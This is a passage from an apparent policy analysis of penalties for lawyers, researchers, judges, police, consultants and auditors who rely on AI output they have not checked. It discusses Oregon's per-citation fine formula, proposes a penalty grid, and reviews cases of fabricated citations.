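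The figure of 210 is the ratio of a press release's effect to an ordinary inspection's, so it is larger if inspections achieve little. It also comes from a system in which publicity was new and local. Lawyers can already read about AI penalties across the country, so one more press release about a fake citation would probably add much less than OSHA's did.

Breaking a workplace safety rule is more like failing to check AI output than drug use or even pollution is. An employer who leaves a hazard in place saves money now, often nothing goes wrong, and many breaches are failures to do something tedious. But the evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly reactions from their workers, and the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and the decline of local news might reduce the effect of publicity. Lawyers would worry more about clients and about colleagues who send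 them work. A solo lawyer whose clients never read legal news might not react to publicity at all.

Johnson's comparison also shows that publicity can have a large effect even when the fine barely changes. Two lawyers fined $2,000 each face very different penalties if one judge names the lawyer and the other, as in *Lacey*, does not. Differences in publicity could therefore matter as much as the differences in fines that people usually compare.

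### Malpractice liability and careful doctors

In most of the studies so far, officials could observe when people broke the rule. Medical malpractice is closer to the lawyer's situation in one respect, because a careless doctor usually doesn't know whether the carelessness will harm the patient. If the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful, patients should do better where the threat is greater.

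Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies and found no evidence that a higher risk of liability went with fewer avoidable hospital admissions or readmissions. Twelve of the studies used other measures of care, such as patient satisfaction and whether doctors followed recommended steps. Seven of those found no association with liability risk, and five found a significant one in some analyses. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

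*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, questions how much the review can show. Mello and colleagues grouped studies of legal changes, some of them subtle, with studies of insurance premiums and past claims. Doctors tend to know the law poorly, and their understanding does not reflect real differences in their risk of being sued. A reform that doctors barely notice can't change their behaviour much, so including many such reforms could hide the effect of a threat that doctors do notice.

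The editorial also notes that poor care can lead to lawsuits, so places with more claims may have worse care even if the claims make doctors more careful. This would bias a simple comparison towards finding no benefit from liability.

Making fines for careless use of AI consistent could change nothing if lawyers didn't know about them. Lawyers probably know more about sanctions for fake citations than doctors know about the details of malpractice law, because the sanctions make the news.

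Changing what the law expects of doctors may do more to improve care than changing what they stand to pay. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, used hospital discharge records to compare care before and after states changed their malpractice rules. They found evidence that care may improve after a state raises the clinical standard it expects doctors to meet, but no evidence that care gets worse after a state lowers that standard or caps the damages patients can receive for losses such as pain and suffering.

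Finding no evidence of harm doesn't prove there was none, especially if the measures of quality miss many mistakes. Doctors may also keep careful habits after the law stops requiring them. If lawyers do the same, courts could relax penalties after a period of strict enforcement without an immediate return to unchecked citations.

The result for higher standards supports proposals to spell out what lawyers must check before they file. A new clinical standard tells doctors what to do, while a damage cap changes only how much a careless doctor might have to pay, much as a change in the size of a fine does for a lawyer. But reading a cited case is simpler than most medical decisions, and many lawyers who skip it already know they should do it, so a clearer instruction may help them less than it helps doctors.

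Malpractice payments are also a weaker personal threat than court fines. Insurers pay most of the damages, and a patient must usually show that the doctor's mistake caused an injury, whereas a judge can fine a lawyer personally for a fake citation that harmed nobody. The weak results for malpractice are therefore a poor guide to the effect of fines, but they are a reasonable basis for thinking that a client's right to sue for negligence is likely to add little deterrence.

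## Setting a penalty scale for lawyers

Judges who want to punish fabricated citations consistently need a way to calculate the penalty. The Oregon Court of Appeals adopted a simple formula in *Ringo* in December 2025, setting penalties of $500 per fabricated citation and $1,000 per invented quotation or false statement of law. Oregon judges have since applied, capped or replaced the formula, and their reasons help show what a better scale would need.

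### Oregon's formula in four cases

The *Ringo* lawyer filed a brief with two nonexistent cases and one invented statement of law attributed to a real case, so the formula came to $2,000. The lawyer apologised without clearly explaining what had happened, so the judges had little reason to think it would not happen again. They set the formula's amounts after looking at other courts' penalties, which ranged from a $1,000 charitable donation in Utah to $10,000 in California, and considered the amounts reasonable at least for a first offence. They didn't explain why a false quotation should carry twice the penalty of a nonexistent case. One justification would be that false quotations are harder to detect, because a quick search exposes an invented case but someone has to open a real case to find that a quotation isn't in it.

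The brief in *Doiban*, an appeal involving the state's liquor and cannabis regulator, had at least 15 fabricated citations and nine false quotations. The formula gave $7,500 for the citations and $9,000 for the quotations, or $16,500 in total. In the extracts that The Volokh Conspiracy published, the judges give three reasons for capping the penalty at $10,000. The lawyer had answered their questions before *Ringo* came out, he had explained in detail how the errors got into the brief, and he reported new office procedures. Because of the cap, the judges didn't count the passages that misdescribed real cases.

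Nine days after *Ringo*, Judge Mark Clarke adopted the formula in the federal case *Couvrette*. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) itemises his two orders. He fined the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, $15,500, which was $500 for each of 15 nonexistent cases and $1,000 for each of eight invented quotations. He also awarded the other side $94,704.38 in legal fees, ordering Brigandi to pay 85% ($80,498.72) and the local counsel, Timothy Murphy, 15% ($14,205.66). Murphy had not written or signed the briefs, but Clarke held that local counsel must do more than lend a bar number and a signature. The formula produced only 14% of the $110,204.38 total.

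News reports of *Couvrette* give different figures. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* rounds the three payments to $80,000, $15,000 and $14,000, which add up to $109,000. Fortune's count of 23 fake citations plus eight quotations would have produced a fine of $19,500 under the formula, $4,000 more than Clarke imposed. Lawyers who learn about penalties from the news can't easily work out how judges set them.

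In *Williams v. Honl*, decided in April 2026, the Oregon Court of Appeals did not apply the formula. The brief cited nine cases, and it attributed to six of them quotations that did not exist or propositions they could not plausibly support. At $1,000 for each of the six, the lawyers would have owed the court at least $6,000. The judges instead made the lawyers on that side pay their opponent's legal fees of $8,044.25.

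The *Williams* judges penalized the lawyer by awarding attorney's fees to the opponent, Honl. This had not been an option in the earlier appeals, where the opponent either had no lawyer, and so no fees to recover, or had not asked for them. Honl's lawyer and her assistant had spent about 23 hours on the case, and a fine paid to the court would not have compensated Honl for that work. They spent most of those hours answering the brief, which they would normally have had to do anyway. But the judges had struck the brief and were allowing a new one, so Honl would have to pay for a second answer. The judges added no fine because the fees were already a significant penalty and they were confident that the lawyer would not do it again. They let the appeal continue because nothing suggested that the client had encouraged the use of fabricated authority.

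### What the formula misses

Under the formula, a judge counts errors and ignores how they came about. The calculated fines in *Doiban* and *Couvrette* were almost the same, at $16,500 and $15,500. But the *Doiban* lawyer filed one bad brief and then kept quiet about it, while Brigandi filed three, the last after his opponents had identified two of the fakes. He then filed amended briefs that left out the invented cases but kept the legal claims they had supported. Clarke called this an attempted cover-up.

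Judges even differ in how they count errors. The *Doiban* judges charged $500 for each nonexistent case and another $1,000 for each false quotation, including some that the lawyer had attributed to those cases. Clarke did not charge Brigandi for three quotations attributed to nonexistent cases, which would have added $3,000 to his fine under the *Doiban* method.

The formula also does not account for harm. The fine in *Ringo* would have been $2,000 whether the opponent had lost an hour or a month, and whether the judges had caught the fakes or relied on them.

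Lawyers may also see a fixed fine as a price, which is why Clarke added legal fees. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and a lawyer might decide that handing research to a chatbot was worth $500 per fake case. For example, if checking a brief costs $900 of a lawyer's time and an unchecked brief contains one fake citation, the formula makes skipping the check cheaper even if the lawyer is certain to be caught.

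*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that when some Israeli day-care centres started to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they did not go back to their old habits when the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine let them feel that they had paid for the extra time. Lawyers may be less likely to see a fine this way, because their fines usually come with a published opinion that clients can find.

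Oregon lawyers cannot count on the formula either. The Oregon Court of Appeals has posted a notice warning that judges may strike a filing, order a payment to the court, award fees or dismiss the appeal. The notice mentions the fee award in *Williams* but gives no amount per error. The formula appears only in opinions, and later judges have treated it as a starting point.

### An illustrative grid

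The American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions*, adopted in 1986 to guide the authorities that discipline lawyers, start from the lawyer's conduct rather than the number of errors. The authority asks what duty the lawyer broke, whether the lawyer acted intentionally, knowingly or negligently, what injury resulted or could have resulted, and which facts make the misconduct more or less serious. For false material in court, the usual outcome is a reprimand if the lawyer was negligent and suspension if the lawyer knew it was false and did nothing. Disbarment is for lawyers who intend to deceive the court and cause, or could cause, serious harm. The standards don't list fine amounts, so a judge can't use them alone to set a fine.

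A court could combine the two approaches by starting with Oregon's amounts and using the bar association's questions to decide on increases. The figures below are only an illustration. Each is a fine for one filing, payable to the court.

| The lawyer's state of mind | Errors in part of the argument | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, with no sign of knowing the risk | $2,000 | $4,000 |
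| Took a known risk, after a warning, training or a firm policy | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Knew the material was false, or hid the problem | $10,000 and referral for discipline | $20,000 and referral for discipline |

The lowest figure is the *Ringo* fine. A lawyer who missed an error but could show that they had opened every cited case would receive a warning.

The bar association's standards would treat the careless lawyer and the one who took a known risk as equally negligent. The grid separates them because a fine can only influence a lawyer who is weighing the risk, and one who has never heard that chatbots invent cases isn't doing that. The columns replace the count of errors with the distinction the *Williams* judges drew between a few bad citations among mostly valid ones and problems that "permeated the brief". A judge can usually see which it is without counting, which would save the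 time that the *Doiban* judges were unwilling to spend.

**Harm.** The lawyer would also pay the opponent's reasonable fees for the work that the fakes caused. The judge should check the bill, as the *Williams* judges did when they removed a court fee and corrected an arithmetical error. Fees would provide much of the deterrence. In the earlier example, skipping the check saves $900 and carries a 9% chance of a penalty, so the average penalty has to reach $10,000 to offset the saving. A $4,000 fine alone is too small, but adding fees like those in *Williams* brings the total to about $12,000.

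If the opponent has no lawyer, as in *Ringo*, the offending lawyer has no legal fees to reimburse and faces only the fine. The court could then charge for the hours its judges and staff spent on the fabricated material. Oregon's appeals judges now record those hours.

The fine would double for a second offence, and a third would go to the licensing body with a recommendation to suspend. A brief should count as a second offence only if the lawyer filed it after learning of the first penalty. Otherwise, a lawyer who filed four bad briefs in a month would count as a repeat offender without ever having ignored a penalty. A lawyer whose explanation to the judge contained new fakes would go straight to the bottom row. The Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition outright after the people who filed it included new fakes in their explanation.

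A lawyer who finds a fake and reports it before anyone else notices should pay no fine, only the fees that the error caused. If an unreported fake has a 20% chance of leading to a $2,000 penalty, a careless lawyer who keeps quiet faces an expected fine of $400, so even halving the fine to $1,000 for those who report would leave silence cheaper. Waiving the fine doesn't reward lawyers for skipping the check, because they have to check to find the fake.

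Once an opponent or a judge had pointed out a fake, the lawyer could halve the fine by telling the court within 14 days where it came from and correcting every argument that relied on it. A lawyer who stayed silent, or quietly swapped in new citations, would move to the bottom row. A careless lawyer with errors in part of a brief would therefore face a certain $1,000 fine for owning up or a possible $10,000 fine for staying silent, and would gain from silence only if the chance of the judge acting was below 10%. That threshold rises to 25% for a lawyer who had taken a known risk, so the incentive to own up is weaker for the people who most need it.

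Judges now vary a good deal in how they treat a lawyer's or litigant's response. *Parade of Horribles*, on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, describes *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, another federal case in Oregon, in which a law firm satisfied the judge by promptly acknowledging two fake citations and taking remedial steps. The firm would have owed $1,000 under either the grid or the formula. At the other extreme, a self-represented man before the Oregon Supreme Court answered his opponent's other arguments but not her complaint that she could not find his authorities. OPB reports that the justices fined him $500 and let him resubmit the document.

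**Ability to pay.** The fine would not exceed a fifth of the lawyer's income for the previous year, if the lawyer asked for this limit and proved the income. Most firms in the recorded cases are small or solo practices, and a court may never collect a fine that a lawyer cannot pay. By 12 June 2026 Brigandi had not paid the $15,500 he owed, and the judge ordered him to explain why that was not contempt. Brigandi later asked the judge to withdraw the sanctions, saying that he had never used AI and citing his health.

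The limit would not apply to legal fees, because the innocent opponent would have to pay whatever the lawyer did not. Oregon already spreads that cost by making law firms share liability for their lawyers' sanctions unless doing so would be unjust.

### *Doiban* and *Couvrette* under the grid

The lawyer in *Doiban* would have been in the bottom row and owed $20,000, because the fakes ran through his whole brief and he left them uncorrected for seven months after his opponent emailed him about them.

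Brigandi's three briefs cited two, seven and six nonexistent cases, and the third also attributed false quotations to real sources. All three briefs belong in the bottom row because Brigandi never told the court where the fabricated material came from. If the judge treated the errors in the first brief as partial and those in the other two as running throughout, the fines would be $10,000, $20,000 and $20,000.

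| | *Doiban* | *Couvrette*, lead lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine under the Oregon formula | $16,500 | $15,500 |
| Fine the judges imposed | $10,000 | $15,500 |
| Fine under the grid | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| The same, if the lawyer earned $150,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Opponent's fees the judges awarded | None | $80,498.72 |

The grid separates two cases that the formula treats as nearly equal, though the limit based on ability to pay removes much of the difference. If each lawyer earned $100,000, both would owe $20,000. Deterring dishonest lawyers therefore has to depend more on the referral for discipline than on the fine.

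An early admission would have helped the *Doiban* lawyer far more under the grid than under the formula. If he had made one within 14 days of the email and the judge had considered him merely careless, he would have owed $2,000. He told the judges that his office had a clear policy against using AI for legal research, and that his staff had found the cases through an ordinary search engine. A judge who thought the policy showed that he knew the risk would have fined him $5,000 instead. Under the formula, he would have owed $16,500 regardless of when he made the admission.

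Two judges could easily disagree about which of those rows fits him, and the 1974 sentencing experiment suggests they often would, even with identical files. Under a grid, such a disagreement can change the fine only by a limited amount, here $3,000, and the judge has to say what the disagreement is about. A court could reduce disagreement further by publishing a few worked examples for each row, which would probably help more than adding rows.

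In the San Diego experiments, students cheated least when they knew only the minimum fine. This suggests that a court could announce the grid's amounts as minimums, which a judge could exceed with written reasons. Lawyers would then find it harder to treat the fines as a price. But a judge who exceeded the minimums often would bring back the unevenness that the grid is meant to reduce.

### Raising the chance of a penalty

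Courts could use smaller fines if they caught and penalised more fabrications. In the first worked example, where the overall chance of a penalty was 4%, a fine had to reach $22,500 to match the $900 saved. If somebody noticed every fabrication and judges took up every one, the chance would rise to 16% and a $5,625 fine would be enough.

A court's electronic filing system could check citations automatically by looking up each one in a database of decisions, comparing the names of the parties and searching the decision for any quoted words. Sending the result to the lawyer before accepting the document would stop many fake citations and quotations from reaching a judge, but lawyers might then rely on the check and stop reading the cases. The system could instead send the result only to the judge.

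That would be a problem because software is best at spotting cases that do not exist. The brief in *Williams* cited real cases, so a lookup would have flagged none of them. Searching for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotations but not the propositions that the cases did not support. The AI checker that Liu and colleagues tested did look for unsupported propositions, but most of its alarms were false, so a person would still have to read the flagged cases.

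**Duties on opposing counsel.** Opposing lawyers are often the first able to spot a fake citation, but they don't always check. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a Minnesota judge reviewing a motion to move the dispute to arbitration found several nonexistent cases that the opposing lawyer had not mentioned. According to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, the judge called this troubling and said that lawyers should do a basic check of each other's citations, but did not sanction the opposing lawyer.

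Opposing lawyers who check citations may find only some of the errors. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight places in one motion where the lawyers had misquoted an authority, misstated what it stood for or relied on one from the wrong jurisdiction. The judge held off on ordering the lawyers to explain, to see whether the other side would use false citations too. The other side did not, but it flagged only one of the eight errors.

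California judges have gone further, holding a lawyer's failure to catch the other side's fake citations against the lawyer's own client. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, an appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award fees to the other side, whose lawyers seem to have learned of the fakes only from the court. In a custody dispute over a dog, one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer missed them and put them into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error but held that the opposing lawyer's client had lost the right to challenge it.

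Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, sees a slippery slope in sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate. Refusing them fees is milder, but it also reduces what the lawyer who cited the fakes has to pay. In *Noland* that lawyer may have escaped a fee award larger than the fine. Where the court has the power, a judge could avoid this by ordering the careless lawyer to pay the court the same sum that the inattentive opponent was refused. Making the dog's owner pay for a lawyer's oversight is harder to defend.

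A duty to check the other side's citations would also make two lawyers do work that one should have done. The duty makes most sense for quickly confirming that each case exists and contains the quoted words. A lawyer preparing a proper answer would have to read the important cases anyway.

**Compulsory reporting.** The lawyer Oliver Roberts argues in Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) that Congress should require the federal courts' administrative office to publish figures on AI-related sanctions. The office already has to publish yearly statistics on sanctions against debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases, and Roberts says this has not interfered with judges' independence. Judges might set more consistent penalties if they could see what others had done in similar cases. But sanctions figures would leave out cases that ended in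 a warning, which account for much of the inconsistency, and they wouldn't make anyone more likely to notice fabricated material.

A California case suggests that mandatory reporting to the licensing body can change the penalties judges set. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that a Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer who had filed several motions with nonexistent cases and false quotations one cent less than the amount that triggers a mandatory notice to the State Bar. The judge very likely chose that figure to avoid the notice, and may have thought that a modest fine was fair but a disciplinary file was not. Courts could remove the threshold and report every finding of fabricated authority, including those that end in a warning, but some judges might then avoid making the finding at all.

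### Keeping useful AI in use

Lawyers can avoid penalties for unchecked AI output by checking it or by giving up AI, and some penalized lawyers have promised to give it up. The lawyer responsible for the *Williams* brief told the judges that she would no longer use generative AI for research, citation, quotation or paraphrase in court papers. When lawyers who would have checked the output properly give up AI, they work more hours and their clients pay higher bills.

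Whether penalties push careful lawyers to give up AI depends on the penalty for an honest mistake. Suppose that AI saves a lawyer $1,500 of time on a brief and that checking its output costs $900, leaving a gain of $600. If a careful lawyer still has a 3% chance of being penalized for a missed fake, the gain disappears once the average penalty reaches $20,000. Under the grid, a careful lawyer would receive a warning and might owe fees. Fees at the level of the *Williams* award would cost an average of $240 per brief, so using AI would still save money. Fees on the scale of *Couvrette* would cost an average of more than $2,400 per brief. A cap on fees for honest mistakes would therefore protect useful AI use better than a lower fine, though the opponent would then bear part of the cost. A federal judge in Massachusetts has already imposed a cap of this kind, limiting a fee award to $10,000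 in a case that Law360 reported.

Oregon may be moving towards less tolerance for such slips. A rule proposed in the Oregon Supreme Court and Court of Appeals' *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would require anyone who signs an appeal document to certify that it contains no fabricated authority, "whether created by artificial intelligence or otherwise". Fabricated authority would include nonexistent law, false quotations, propositions not reasonably related to the cited source and invented facts. The rule would take effect on 1 January 2027 if the courts adopt it. Treating all fabrications alike is sensible, because it gives lawyers no reason to prefer one tool over another so long as they check. But the proposed text has no exception for someone who checked carefully and missed an error, so judges would have to protect that person when they set the penalty.

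In both *Ringo* and *Williams*, the Oregon Court of Appeals also went beyond asking for checks. It required any replacement brief by the same lawyer to include a certificate that the lawyer had written it without a generative AI draft, read every source cited and verified that each one existed. In *Williams*, the judges added that having AI write a brief and then merely checking its citations "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". They have a point about legal skill, since a lawyer who only checks citations may never notice that the argument is weak. But the ban on AI drafts adds little protection against fabricated citations once the lawyer has read every source.

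The certificate's distinction between tools is also awkward. Lawyers may still use Westlaw and Lexis for research, but the *Williams* judges pointed to a federal appeal, *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer traced false quotations to Westlaw's AI program, CoCounsel. A lawyer could obey the ban by avoiding ChatGPT and still file a false quotation from CoCounsel. Reading the cited case would catch the error whichever program produced it.

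## Penalty scales for other professions

The grid for lawyers relies on opponents with a reason to find mistakes and on citations that anyone can look up. Few other professions have both. If an AI tool puts the wrong drug into a patient's notes, the error might go unnoticed until the patient has taken the drug. The harm can be far greater than in most court cases, and the mistake can be much less likely to be discovered. In the basic deterrence model, both are reasons for a larger fine, but no authority would impose a fine above a certain size.

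| Group | What they have to check | Who tends to notice an error | Who can penalise | Outcomes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | That each reference exists and supports the claim | Conference organisers, moderators, outside researchers with software | Journals, conferences, preprint servers, universities | Rejected papers; threat of a one-year ban |
| Judges | Authorities cited in a ruling | The losing party | Higher courts, conduct bodies, legislatures | Withdrawn rulings; no US discipline known |
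| Police | Intelligence and evidence | Defence lawyers, politicians, journalists | Their force, misconduct panels | Open investigations |
| Consultants | Sources and findings in a client's report | Outside readers, if the client publishes it | The client, under the contract | A partial refund |
| Auditors | Evidence behind their opinion on a company's accounts | Inspectors who read a sample of files | Audit regulators, professional bodies | None known |
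| Clinicians | AI-written notes and AI advice | The patient or the next clinician, often nobody | Licensing bodies, employers, civil courts | No discipline known |

The blanks concern published decisions about unverified AI output. A licensing body may have closed a complaint with private advice.

### Researchers

Invented references in research papers are the easiest of these errors to measure, because software can search for each title. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The search misses some real works, so the researchers treated the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT's release as the normal error rate and counted only the rise since then. They estimated that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

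Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references get past the moderators of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. In biology papers first posted on a similar site, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the journal version.

Publishers seldom act on fabricated references after a paper is published. A Columbia University team led by Maxim Topaz found 2,810 biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that publishers had done nothing about more than 98% of them by February 2026. ThePrint gives 98.4%, which means publishers had acted on about 45 papers. The figure may reflect poor detection more than leniency, since many publishers probably didn't know about the references before Topaz's team looked.

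Conferences that find invented references treat them quite differently. In 2026 ACL, a leading conference on computer processing of language, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after software flagged suspicious references and senior organisers confirmed that they did not exist. The authors then had to resubmit through the normal process.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, learned only after its December 2025 meeting that it had accepted papers with invented citations. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that the company GPTZero counted more than 100 such citations. Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, puts the number of affected papers at 53 or more and describes a dispute over whether to retract such papers or let the authors correct them.

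Timing explains part of the difference, since ACL could act before publication and a retraction stays on an author's record. But a researcher with one fake reference among sixty still can't predict whether they will have to correct it or lose the whole paper. ICLR, another AI conference, bases the penalty partly on honesty, and rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it.

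The heaviest general penalty comes from arXiv, which announced a one-year ban in May 2026 for authors who leave "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, says that banned authors must afterwards get each paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that only some returning authors face that condition and that it typically ends after three papers.

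Supporters and critics of the ban disagree about whom it will mainly affect. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, welcomes it because she sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell authorship of papers. But Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread thinly across many otherwise ordinary papers. On arXiv, the affected papers' senior authors had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than comparable authors. Strict enforcement would therefore fall heavily on inexperienced researchers, for whom a year's ban could mean missing a job or a grant.

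Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban strictly. He points out that thousands of manuscripts a year would qualify, and staff would have to judge each one and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, he argues, authors will have little incentive to check. Hawaii's probation officers had the same problem before HOPE, when the penalty was too laborious to use often.

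In October arXiv capped submissions per author, a measure that requires no finding of fault, because moderators could not keep up with a volume that had doubled in two years (Gault, 2026). It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A cap limits how many unchecked papers one person can post, but it also restricts honest authors who write many papers.

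A proportionate scale for researchers could start with an automatic check of every reference at submission. The journal or preprint server would return any paper with a fake reference for correction, and most authors would lose more from a delay of a few weeks than from the hour it takes to check. Bans could then be reserved for repeat offenders and for papers that nobody seems to have read before submission. After publication, an isolated fake reference needs a correction notice, but the paper may need to be retracted if its main claim depends on that reference.

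People would have to confirm that each suspected reference is fake before imposing any penalty. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* withdrew an earlier estimate that 17.0% of the references in a set of AI survey papers could not be resolved, because errors in reading PDF files had produced many of the apparent fakes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references in computing education papers were real works with wrong or variant details, but 30 were invented.

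### Judges

In 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors (ABA Journal, *who or what is to blame*). Both later confirmed to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI had caused the errors. One said an intern had used it and the other blamed a clerk, but the judges had signed the final rulings (The Washington Times, 2025).

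Neither judge is known to have faced discipline, and Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* had suggested that neither would. Litigants can file a complaint against a judge, which goes to a higher court. The law professor Amy Schmitz told The Washington Times (2025) that impeachment was possible but unlikely, and that public pressure and media exposure often work best.

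Lawyers who blame a subordinate can fare worse. In April 2026, a federal magistrate judge fined California lawyer Lenden Webb mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed fabricated citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

There are reasons to treat judges differently. A party can appeal against a bad ruling, and officials who could fine judges for errors might use that power to influence decisions. But these reasons concern who should punish judges, and they don't make checking less important. A ruling can also do harm immediately. For example, Wingate's temporary restraining order blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes.

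Courts in India disagreed about how serious such an error is. A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh cited four precedents invented by an AI tool when settling objections in a land dispute. The state's High Court held that fake citations do not invalidate an order if the legal reasoning is sound, according to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*. DW reports that in late February 2026 the Supreme Court called the judge's use of fake citations misconduct. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* describes a more tentative order, in which the judges said they would examine the consequences and who was accountable.

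In a California dispute over a dog, the appeals court imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyer who had cited fake cases. The court commissioner who signed the order containing them has since become a judge. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that the appeals court warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders.

That warning concerned a document that lawyers had drafted. When ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) appeared, no court had said what checks judges must make when they use AI themselves. It describes a Northwestern University survey in which 61.6% of 112 federal judges had used AI in their work, and 45.5% said their court administration had provided no training. Only 22% of the invited judges replied, so the rates among all judges could be quite different.

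Wingate's remedy is a good basis for a general rule. According to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, a second clerk in his chambers now reviews each draft, which must be accompanied by printouts of all the cited cases. Neals put in place a written ban on using AI for research, which is a weaker safeguard because his intern had already broken the unwritten ban.

Courts could require the print-outs from every judge. A judge who withdraws a ruling because it contained invented material could also have to publish a notice explaining what went wrong, and a second such ruling could go to a conduct body. The notice would address an objection from Mississippi's attorney general, who said Wingate could not reverse his ruling just by deleting it.

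### Police

In October 2025 the authorities in Birmingham barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, partly because of an earlier match that never took place but appeared in output from Microsoft's Copilot. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI, then admitted in a letter to MPs that it had, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

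Jacques (2026) reports in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* that the police inspectorate concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, had influenced the recommendation. Officers are least likely to check an invented fact when it supports a decision.

Guildford retired in January 2026 and received £57,800, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, said that his retirement did not end its interest in his actions. In August the IOPC (2026) told Guildford, three officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. Guildford is accused of gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable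 investigated for gross misconduct* (2026). More than nine months after the match, nobody had received a formal penalty.

The investigators have to consider both carelessness and knowing deception, and a proportionate scale would separate them, as the lawyers' grid does. A written warning and training might be enough for an officer who copied a claim from Copilot without checking it. Anyone who knowingly misled Parliament would deserve dismissal or, if already retired, a bar on returning to police work. It isn't yet clear whether anyone did so knowingly.

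Two allegations against police officers have also emerged in Derbyshire. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reports that the force took the accused officer off frontline duties. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether a senior detective let Copilot make decisions in criminal cases. Deliberately faking evidence would be a serious offence with or without AI, so it needs no separate penalty scale.

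People can lose their freedom because of a false briefing, and a later fine can't give it back, so it would be better to stop the error before anyone acts on it. Each factual claim could link to its source, and a second officer could open the links before the force uses the briefing.

### Consultants and auditors

In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee for a government report on the welfare system, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that the team had used a generative AI model.

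No licensing body regulates consulting as such, so the client's contract was the main source of penalties. A partial refund alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose checking a report costs A$10,000, and an unchecked report has a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the firm a refund of A$100,000. The expected refund is A$5,000, so skipping the check is cheaper. The worldwide publicity probably cost Deloitte more than the refund did, but a private client might never publish a report or disclose its errors.

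Clients can raise the chance of detection with little effort. If one reference in ten is fake, a client who opens 20 references has an 88% chance of finding at least one fake. A contract could require the firm to disclose its use of AI and supply a copy of every source, and let the client withhold the whole fee if the references are fake. Governments could also publish each refund and the reason for it, so that other firms learn about the risk.

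Auditors can already be penalised for inadequate work even if it causes no harm. Auditing standards require them to keep a file showing the evidence for their conclusions. Regulators such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States and the Financial Reporting Council in the United Kingdom inspect a sample of these files and can penalise both the firm and the partner in charge. Neither regulator is known to have penalised anyone for unverified AI output.

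The lack of cases may mean only that inspectors don't see the errors. If an AI tool summarises a lease wrongly but fluently, an inspector who reads the summary in the file has little reason to check the lease itself. The firms may not notice the errors either. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council reported that the largest UK firms were not formally measuring how automated tools, including AI, affected the quality of their audits.

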